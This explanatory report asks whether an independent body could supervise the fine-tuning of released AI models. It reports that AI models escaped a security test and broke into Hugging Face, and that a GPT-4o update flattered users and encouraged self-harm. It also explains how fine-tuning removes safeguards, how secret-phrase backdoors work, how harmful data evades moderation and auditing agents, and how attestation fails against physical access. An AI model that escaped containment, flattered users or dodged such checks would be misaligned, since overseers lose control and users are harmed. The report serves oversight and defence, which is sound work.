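# Can an independent third party supervise the fine-tuning of AI models after release?

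## What fine-tuning changes and what a supervisor would need

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on new data. Companies, researchers and hobbyists use it to adapt a general-purpose model to a task or a language, but it can also remove behaviour that the original developer added for safety. A developer that keeps its model on its own machines decides who may fine-tune it and on what terms. Many developers publish their models for anyone to download, and after that they can't control or observe further training. Whether a body independent of both the developer and whoever does the training could supervise it depends partly on technology (what the body could observe) and partly on law and politics (what it could do about what it saw, and who would let it).

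### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Numbers called weights determine how the function behaves. A small model has about a billion of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. The software that runs a model is fairly standard, so anyone who has the file of weights effectively has the model. The weights contain both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline questions about nerve agents. Safeguards, meaning trained behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, are not stored in a separate part of the model that the developer could lock before release.

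Training sets the weights by small corrections. The training software takes an example, computes how probable the model made the desired answer, nudges the weights so that the answer becomes slightly more probable, and goes on to the next example. Fine-tuning is this procedure started from weights that already work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its aim as a formula. With θ for the existing weights and Δθ for the change to them, fine-tuning on *m* examples looks for the Δθ that minimises

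$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

where *u* is a user's request, *s* the standing instructions that accompany it, and *a* the answer the fine-tuner wants. Minimising the sum means making the wanted answers as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula depends on what those answers contain. The arithmetic is the same for polite refusals and for weapon recipes, so a supervisor who saw only the arithmetic could not tell a dangerous run from a harmless one.

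An adapter achieves the same effect with fewer resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to each large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, which holds 100 million weights, thin grids of 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000 hold a total of 160,000. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. In that test, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of roughly 10,000 and appeared to work about as well as training all of them. The resulting adapter is a small file that people can share separately from the model it modifies.

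### From chat window to download

A chat interface gives users the least access to a model. The user types, the model answers, and the weights stay fixed on the developer's machines. Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more access. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the customer uploads a file of examples, the developer runs the training in private, and the customer gets an address for using the resulting model but never receives its weights. On OpenAI's service in 2023, customers could change only one setting, the number of passes through the data. Other companies sell the same service for models they did not make.

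Open-weight models give users the widest access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, defines them as models whose parameters the public can download. It uses this term rather than "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and process. Users can run the weights, change them, and publish the changed version, which is a derivative of the original.

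A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream users choose to install it.

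Users often want this freedom from the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the website where most open-weight models are published. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that safety restrictions on commercial models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attackers' code, so the company ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, without sending sensitive data outside. A supervisor who asks to inspect such a system is asking for access that its owner chose an open-weight model to avoid giving.

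### How far safeguards come off

The best-known early evidence is the 2023 work of Qi and colleagues. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

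The researchers also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. One pass through the data raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. They suggest that the model may be forgetting its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. For a supervisor, then, a fine-tuner's good intentions are weak evidence that the resulting model is safe.

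However, the measured harm from fine-tuning on harmless data depends on what one counts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also used Alpaca, and scored the resulting models on whether their answers were harmful and whether they complied with the request. Compliance was generally higher, since a model can comply with a harmful request and still give a safe answer. In the smallest Llama model tested, with a billion weights, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the training data, while compliance rose overall. Qi and colleagues counted harmful answers, not just missing refusals, so this finding does not undermine their result. But a supervisor who required a minimum refusal rate could fail a model that a test for harmful answers would pass.

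A newer paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), measures how much danger a model's safeguards hold back. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference in that product between the model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. On questions about biological weapons, the released Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests and the models without safeguards with up to 95%, while accuracy on the knowledge test hardly changed.

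That last finding explains why the gap grows with size. Accuracy rose from around 55% in the version with one billion weights to about 85% in the version with 405 billion, yet most of the released models scored below 0.05 on the combined measure, whatever their size. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.03 if it complies with 4% of dangerous requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. A model with 55% accuracy that also complies with 95% scores only 0.52. Removing the safeguards from a larger model therefore exposes more dangerous capability. Dombrowski and colleagues saw the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, and conclude that anyone who tests only the guarded version will misjudge the risk of release.

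The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two model families, that the safeguards were not designed to resist fine-tuning, and that they used the product of two proxies instead of a direct measure. Models stripped of their safeguards by fine-tuning usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though the loss shrank as models grew. A second technique, which edits the weights directly without any training, avoided this loss. A body that watched only for training runs would miss it.

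In 2026, fine-tuning could still make models stop refusing most harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of a proposed defence, also tested models without the defence after training an adapter on ten harmful examples. Attacks on Google's Gemma-2-2B then succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three of the study's tests, with refusals below 30%. For Qwen2.5-7B the success rate was between 72% and 79%, and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights failed in the same way. These are all small models from 2024, but greater size seems to offer little protection. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) put the same requests to a range of fine-tuned models, and some with 8 or 27 billion weights were as compliant as several with one or two billion, or gave more garbled answers.

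Some of the strongest current models have safeguards so weak that fine-tuning has little to remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. This finding calls for some caution because the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with earlier Chinese releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes its tests as largely unimpeded by safeguards. Supervising the fine-tuning of models like these could at most catch people adding dangerous skills, because the models barely refuse harmful requests to begin with.

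Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards and then published. They also note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How close open models are to the frontier

All this matters more because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight release from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The research group Epoch AI, using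 its own index, had earlier put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Developers may have had stronger models in private for some time before releasing them.

Cyberattack skills are the best-studied dangerous ability. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in this area, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April, and 171 for the best closed models in October. AISI and Barry used different tests, so their estimates do not show that the lag has grown.

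A lag in months also averages over very different tasks. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on a graded test of exploit-building, 32% to 24%, but it did not get as far as running code of its own choosing inside the target software on any of 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models, with their outer safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

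The lag that matters for supervision is the time between when a guarded, closed model acquires an ability and when anyone can fine-tune a model that has it. A supervisor who needed a year to prepare for each new ability would always be late. The developer and the fine-tuner will also often live under different governments, which makes supervision harder. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

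### What supervision requires

A supervisor has to know that a fine-tuning run is taking place. This is easy on a hosted service, because the service does the training. Once the weights are public, a run need not leave any trace outside the machines that perform it. Tse and colleagues write that the original developer can then no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Chan and colleagues add that as fine-tuning gets cheaper there will be more models to examine, some from anonymous makers, and that even a dedicated organisation might not keep up.

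The supervisor also has to know what the fine-tuning run does. It could inspect the training data or test the finished model, but Qi and colleagues showed that each check can miss harmful fine-tuning. Ten training examples with no toxic words passed every moderation system they tried, yet raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. They also built a model that gave harmful answers only 4.2% of the time in ordinary testing, but 63.3% of the time when the request included a secret phrase. Access to both the data and the weights would be better than access to only one, though a careful cheat could still avoid detection.

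The supervisor must also be able to verify what it has learned. A fine-tuner can describe one run and carry out another, or submit a clean model for testing and deploy a different one. Verification requires evidence, which the fine-tuner could not have fabricated, that the declared data and starting weights produced the derivative model. Showing that no other run went unreported is harder still, because even a perfect record of the declared runs provides no evidence about undeclared ones.

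The supervisor must also be able to halt a fine-tuning run, block the release of the resulting model, have a derivative taken down, or punish whoever made it. How much these powers achieve depends on when they are used. A supervisor with the power to keep the new weights from leaving the machine can prevent their spread completely. Once the weights are out, it can still take action against people and websites, but this won't remove the copies already made.

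A company that offers hosted fine-tuning of its own model is well placed on all four counts, and some already check their customers. But this is not independent supervision, because the company sells the service it supervises, sets its own standard for passing, and decides what the public hears about failures. OpenAI was screening customers' training data in 2023 when Qi and colleagues ran their harmful examples through its service. To their knowledge, the screening did not react, and these outside researchers told the company themselves. From here on, an independent supervisor means one that is neither the original developer nor the fine-tuner. That position makes it more credible, but also means it starts with no access to the fine-tuning run. Access must come from the hosting service, the owner of the machines, the hardware itself, or the fine-tuner under legal compulsion.

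### Four fine-tuners

Who could supervise fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuner's circumstances, and four cases cover most of the range. In the hosted case, a customer sends examples to a service that runs the training on its own machines, so the service sees the data, the run and the result. In the cloud case, the fine-tuner downloads an open-weight model and trains it on processors rented from a compute provider. The provider knows who pays and how much they use, but does not ordinarily look at what the processors compute.

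In the own-hardware case, the fine-tuner owns the machines, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its intruders, so no second party is involved. From outside, a criminal with a model stripped of its safeguards looks the same as a hospital with private records. In the non-cooperating case, the fine-tuner works in a country whose government will not help the supervisor, so orders, inspections and fines have no force there, whoever owns the machines.

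The last two cases are less common among the largest open-weight models than they may sound. Tse and colleagues observe that these models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, and that the risk of their misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they note that one malicious modification, once published, can reach many users. Someone who has never fine-tuned anything could then download a stripped model made in a non-cooperating country.

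## Hosted fine-tuning services

An independent supervisor could oversee a hosted service with existing technology, but would need the host's cooperation or a law that compels it. What the supervisor could learn depends on how the customer and host divide the work and which records the host keeps.

### A job from upload to delivery

Usually, the customer opens an account, picks a base model, uploads a file of examples and chooses a few settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three main settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter, and the size of each update to the weights. The host therefore knows the paying account, the chosen model and the full training data before training starts. It can refuse the customer or the file. It could show a supervisor the whole file, a random sample, or only a count of refusals and the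 reasons for them.

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, automatically screens the training file for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If any such content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. However, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) shows that data screening can miss harmful training.

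The host runs the training on its own machines, so it can log the starting weights, the training data and the intermediate versions of the model, and it can stop the job at any point. A supervisor reading the log later would have to trust that nobody had edited it, unless the host had used cryptography when recording it to make later edits detectable.

Then the host tests the finished model. Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful, using thresholds that customers can't change. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, from instructions for crimes to sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark, and a model must pass all 13 to go into service. OpenAI writes the results for each category into the job's event log, which it could share with a supervisor. Microsoft keeps only the verdict,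 "deployable or not deployable", and does not store the training data for the evaluation, so a supervisor could not later check from that record whether a verdict was right.

Finally, the host either serves the new model from its own machines or hands over the weights. A host that serves the model can keep monitoring how people use it and cut off their access.

### Training by remote instruction

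Tinker is the first product of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes it as a service for researchers and developers who want to train open-weight models without managing the machines. At launch, Tinker offered models from Meta and Alibaba.

Tinker's customers write their own training program and run it on their own computer. The program sends short instructions to the host, which holds the model and does the heavy computing. Thinking Machines lists the main instructions. `forward_backward` sends a batch of examples and a loss function, which scores how far the model's outputs are from the wanted answers. The host then calculates how each trainable weight should change, and `optim_step` applies the change. `sample` makes the model generate text, and other instructions save and load weights. Tinker trains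 only LoRA adapters.

The host can see every batch as it arrives, along with the scoring, the text the customer samples, and each saved version. It does not see the customer's program, so it does not know how the customer chose the examples or what will come next. It also may not have a complete file to screen before the first step. It therefore has to do any screening batch by batch, and may not be able to judge the data as a whole until much of the training is over. However, the host can stop between any two instructions and test saved versions during the run. A supervisor could ask for the log of instructions, a random selection of batches, or access to the saved versions.

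Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor use of the service, by automated or manual review. The company may also remove customers' content and immediately suspend customers who break the rules or create a security risk. These are most of the powers a supervisor would want, but the contract does not require the company to use them.

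The same terms restrict what an outsider may see. Thinking Machines promises to use customers' data only to provide the service and comply with the law, and to limit access to confidential data to staff and contractors who need it. It can show the data to others if the customer agrees in writing or the law requires it, though it must normally warn the customer before a legally required disclosure. It may share usage statistics with third parties only in aggregated or anonymised form. So without a legal order or customers' consent, an outside supervisor would get little more than these statistics. Thinking Machines could perhaps avoid this limit by hiring the supervisor as a contractor, but it would then be choosing and paying its own supervisor.

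### What the large providers still offer

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which supplied much of the early evidence about fine-tuning risks. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which gives no reason for the closure, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

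Google still offers fine-tuning of Gemini and serves the results from its own machines. It also fine-tunes open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GLM. Google saves the new weights for these models to the customer's storage, and the customer can export them from there. The instructions mention no safety test after training and before delivery, though Google may run one without documenting it there. Customers can also start from their own weights, including those of a model from Hugging Face, if the model has the same architecture as a supported one. A customer could therefore bring a model whose safeguards someone else had already removed.

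Amazon's list of models is older. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, several Llama 3 models, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. But Amazon has also been adding open-weight models for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), the customer supplies the scoring rule, which can be a program or another AI model acting as judge. A supervisor would have to examine this rule as well as the data, because it determines what the model learns.

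### Auditing agents

Reading thousands of training files by hand would be slow and expensive, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI models. Egler and colleagues, one of whom works at Thinking Machines, built an auditing agent from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, run Qi and colleagues' standard set of harmful requests, and write small programs. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes drawn from published attacks and five harmless ones, repeating each audit 20 times.

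With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a threshold where 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm. The table shows how the detection rate changed with the agent's access and the number of false alarms allowed.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
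| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, ten audits reviewed by an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The most useful finding for a supervisor is how much the training data helps an auditor. An auditor that could only question the models caught almost nothing. With the data, it could guess what the training was for and test that guess on the fine-tuned model. A supervisor should therefore ask the host for the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and not accept chat access alone.

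The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only five harmless models, audited 100 times in total, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. With all the tools, allowing that one false alarm raises the share of harmful jobs caught from 6.2% to 56.2%. Having an eleventh agent review ten separate audits looks more promising, since it caught 49.4% with no false alarms.

Even with a true false-positive rate of 1%, a large host would have many false alarms to investigate. Suppose a host runs 100,000 jobs a year and 100 of them are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of those, but it would also flag about 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, or roughly 18 false alarms for each malicious job caught. The rate of malicious jobs in this example is invented, but such jobs are presumably rare at most hosts.

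Some false alarms were arguably justified. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The auditor scored the job as risky because the resulting model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues also warn that a strong enough auditor can prompt a harmless model into misbehaving. They do not consider the auditing agent ready for production, because attackers would still often evade it. A stronger auditing model might do better, but attackers can use stronger models too.

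The method also relies on the model being safe before fine-tuning began. That is a reasonable assumption when a developer hosts its own model, but not when the customer supplies the starting weights, as Google permits. If the safeguards were already gone, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning might show no deterioration. The auditor would need to compare the fine-tuned model with the original developer's release.

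Later work has looked at auditing with less information. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. The auditors' success depended greatly on how the models had been trained. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and extra training not to admit the behaviour made models harder to audit. Because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the results don't show how often the same auditor would wrongly report one in a model without any.

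Two other methods examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *CANARY* (2026) compares this activity in the base model and the fine-tuned one, and needs no examples labelled as harmful or harmless. It can also suppress the suspect part of the activity while the model runs, which cut measured harm from 70% to 10% in the researchers' test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is meant for an auditor who receives a finished model without being told what to look for. The model does not have to write anything, so the auditor would not have to produce and store dangerous answers. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a host could give a supervisor without giving it to the public.

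Automatic checks already cause disputes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, developers complained that OpenAI had rejected clean files as unsafe without a useful explanation. These are customers' descriptions of their own data, and some of the rejections may have been correct. An independent supervisor that heard appeals could check whether they were.

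### After the download

Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, can download the weights they have trained. The *API Reference* describes how Tinker identifies each training run and saved version, and returns a signed link to an archive of the weights. Thinking Machines can't see how customers then train, change or use the downloaded weights. Microsoft does not let customers download the models they fine-tune for its serverless service, so those models stay on Microsoft's systems.

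On a service like Tinker, a supervisor could require the host to hold the weights until an audit was complete. Once the customer has downloaded them, the host has few sanctions left. When Thinking Machines ends a contract, it normally keeps the customer's stored weights available for another 30 days. It can deny this period to a customer who broke the rules, but that customer still has everything already downloaded. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, even after download. It forbids removing safeguards to produce prohibited content and gives an address for reporting incidents, but includes no right to inspect anyone's machines.

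Strict checks may also just send customers elsewhere. Other hosts can offer the open-weight models on Tinker, and moving a training program can be easy. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to send Tinker-style instructions to a server of the customer's choice. Together AI's *API Reference* lists operations with the same names as Tinker's, `forward_backward` and `optim_step`, for training either an adapter or the full weights. Customers could also move to Amazon, which extended its managed service to twelve more open-weight models in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). If one host held every job for an audit and its competitors did not, it would lose dishonest customers and also honest ones who were in a hurry. A common rule for all hosts in a country would remove that disadvantage, but customers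 could still go abroad or download the base model and train it privately.

Tinker's terms bar uploads of legally protected health and financial information, so a hospital fine-tuning a model on patient records would have to find another service or use its own machines.

Of the four cases, this mechanism fully covers only hosted fine-tuning, and only until the weights leave the host. The cloud and own-hardware cases involve no fine-tuning host. The mechanism covers a fine-tuner in a non-cooperating country only if they choose a host in a cooperating one. Tinker's terms exclude customers in countries under comprehensive sanctions, so the host won't see what they train.

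### Hosting as a stage before release

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines argues that a developer should widen access to a powerful model in stages, with hosted fine-tuning between inference access and open weights. Inference access lets customers use the model but not change it. Hosted fine-tuning lets them bring their own data and training methods, which the company thinks captures most of the benefits of openness. It accepts that this allows worse misuse than inference access does, but argues that the risk is still lower than that of publishing the weights, because the host can monitor customers, maintain safeguards and revoke access. Vetted defenders can also use the service to build protective tools before everyone has the model.

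The argument depends on the base weights being unavailable anywhere else. This holds for Gemini. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the setting that delivers weights to a customer's storage is available only for open models. Thinking Machines' contracts could support the same arrangement. Its service terms exclude its own models from download unless it agrees otherwise, and a separate research tier lets people use some of its proprietary models but not fine-tune or download them. But Tinker launched with Meta and Alibaba models that were already public, so if Thinking Machines suspends a customer who is fine-tuning Llama, the customer can download the model elsewhere.

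OpenAI's history is decent evidence for the argument. After Qi and colleagues' attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, OpenAI could still close its fine-tuning service to most customers, but Meta had no similar way to restrict the copies of Llama-2 that people had already downloaded.

Thinking Machines did not use the stage for its own first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that the full weights were on Hugging Face and that the model was available for fine-tuning on Tinker. The company had concluded from safety tests that release would add little risk beyond existing open models, and its framework recommends the most open option the evidence supports. The decision was consistent with the argument but did not test it, because customers' fine-tuning on Tinker could not have informed a release that happened at the same time.

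The hosted stage is also likely to be short. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, and once another developer publishes an equally capable model, holding back this one protects much less. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the stages have to move quickly. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or pausing the process, but says it will publish more detailed criteria. For now, the developer that wants to release a model also judges whether the hosted stage went well enough. An independent supervisor with access to the host's logs and audits could make that judgement while the weights are still on the host's machines.

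## Remote attestation by the hardware

A hosted service loses control of a model once the customer downloads the weights. Remote attestation could extend supervision to other people's machines, because it lets someone confirm remotely which program a machine is running before sending it secrets. Cloud companies already sell the underlying technology to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. To supervise fine-tuning, a developer would use the same technology to hide the weights from the person training them.

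### How a machine proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes three protections. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, it detects tampering with that memory, and it can sign a report identifying the software it loaded at launch. Remote attestation means using that report to convince someone elsewhere that the processor loaded that software.

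The process begins in the factory. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When the protected environment starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The verifier, here the supervisor's computer, sends a random number that it has never used before, called the challenge. For software *s*, challenge *n* and a public encryption key *k* that the environment has just generated, the chip returns

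$$\left(h,\ n,\ k,\ \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(h, n, k)\right), \qquad h = \mathrm{Hash}(s)$$

The verifier accepts the report if the signature comes from a chip that the manufacturer has certified, *n* is the number the verifier just sent, and *h* is on the verifier's list of approved programs. Because *n* is new each time, the owner can't replay an old report after switching to different software. The verifier can then use the key *k* to send a secret over the owner's network that only this environment can decrypt.

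A machine for AI work needs two such reports, because an ordinary processor runs the program while AI processors do most of the arithmetic. In Asad and Grunseid's set-up, Intel's processor signs one and Nvidia's signs the other. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI inside protected environments, the Nvidia check confirms that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product and that its protected mode is on.

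An attestation report identifies the program at launch but not the data it later receives, so an approved training program could still train a model on weapon recipes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a framework called TALOS that also monitors a program for injected code and other deviations while it runs. This would detect changes to the program during training, but not harmful training data. Any check on the data has to be part of the approved program.

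### Publishing a model under lock

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes "controlled deployment", in which only particular machines can decrypt a model, and only with its safeguards in place. A version for fine-tuning might work as follows. The developer encrypts the weights before publishing them, so anyone can download them but nobody can use them without the key. The independent supervisor runs a server that sends the key only to machines that attest to running approved training software. That software decrypts the weights inside protected memory, applies the supervisor's policy to the data and the training method, and trains the model. It then encrypts the new weights before they leave protected memory. Otherwise, a user could train on one harmless sentence and obtain the whole model unencrypted.

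Suppose a drug company wants to adapt such a model to predict side effects, using 20,000 confidential records. It downloads the encrypted weights and starts the approved program on its own server. The program requests the key to the weights, the key server sends a challenge, and the company's processors return their signed reports. The hash is on the list and the manufacturer has not withdrawn the chips' certificates, so the key server encrypts that key with *k* and sends it.

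The program now unlocks the weights and screens the records. It removes 150 that describe how to make highly toxic compounds and trains on the rest. It then tests the new model with a fixed set of dangerous requests, and the model answers more of them than the policy allows. The program deletes the new weights and shows the company that the model failed the test.

If an engineer at the company edits the program to skip the test, the program's hash changes. When the program restarts, the chip signs a report containing the new hash, and the key server withholds the key because that hash isn't on its list. The engineer can write the old hash into a forged report but can't produce the chip's signature for it.

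The supervisor receives the attestation reports and perhaps the test result, but none of the company's records. This is an advantage over hosted fine-tuning. A hospital that can't upload patient data to Tinker could train on its own premises and still let an outsider confirm that the required checks took place.

However, attestation proves only that a check ran, and the check may be poor. Qi and colleagues' ten examples without toxic words would presumably get past the same moderation systems inside a protected environment. A dishonest user could also try hundreds of slightly different datasets in private until one passed, unless the program reported every attempt or the key server limited their number. Encrypting the weights also does not prevent a user from putting many questions to the locked model and training an unlocked one on the answers.

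### What current processors can do

Nvidia's current processors support most of the steps above. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without the protection on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors. The table shows how much the protection slowed the work.

| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Training a model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% (13.95 to 15.8 seconds a step) |
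| Training a 43-billion-weight model that uses only some weights at a time | 11% (2.16 to 2.40 seconds) |
| Training the 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 24% (14.5 to 18.0 seconds) |
| Answering requests on eight processors, well configured | about 3% |
| Answering requests on one processor, standard software | 34–39% |

The arithmetic hardly slows down. In training, all the overhead comes from encrypting the data that processors send each other. The large figure for standard software reflects a scheduling problem that patches almost eliminate. At 16-bit precision, a fine-tuning job that costs $1,000 in rented machine time would cost about $110 to $130 more, which is unlikely to stop anyone from adopting the scheme.

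Models too large for one machine are a bigger problem. With the protection on, Nvidia blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different machines, so data must go through the CPUs instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. The eight B200s in one machine have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 2,000. Someone could still train an adapter for such a model on one machine by compressing the original weights, but retraining all of them would take several machines.

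Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection is secure rather than testing it, and measured its overhead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that attestation still needs research and development before governments could rely on it to enforce rules. One reason it gives is that Nvidia's protection did not yet work across several processors. The B200 results remove this objection for a single machine but not for a large cluster. The same paper considers protected environments better suited to small, bounded jobs than to training a frontier model from scratch, and most fine-tuning jobs are small.

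Other designs put less inside the protected environment. Gomes describes keeping part of a model there and running the rest on ordinary hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design that trains at full speed outside the environment, then uses the environment only to recompute a sample of logged steps.

### When the owner has a screwdriver

Trusted execution environments protect against attackers who control a machine's software, including its operating system. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that they are not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the hardware, and that researchers with such access have defeated protections of this kind. Anyone relying on an attestation report must therefore judge separately where the machine is and who has physical access to it. According to the survey, hardware makers and cloud operators offer these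 products together because the cloud company can guard the building.

That arrangement works when the cloud company's customer is the one who needs protection. If a fine-tuner uses their own machine, the person being supervised also controls physical access to the hardware, and the attestation report doesn't show whether the chip is in a locked data centre or on the fine-tuner's workbench.

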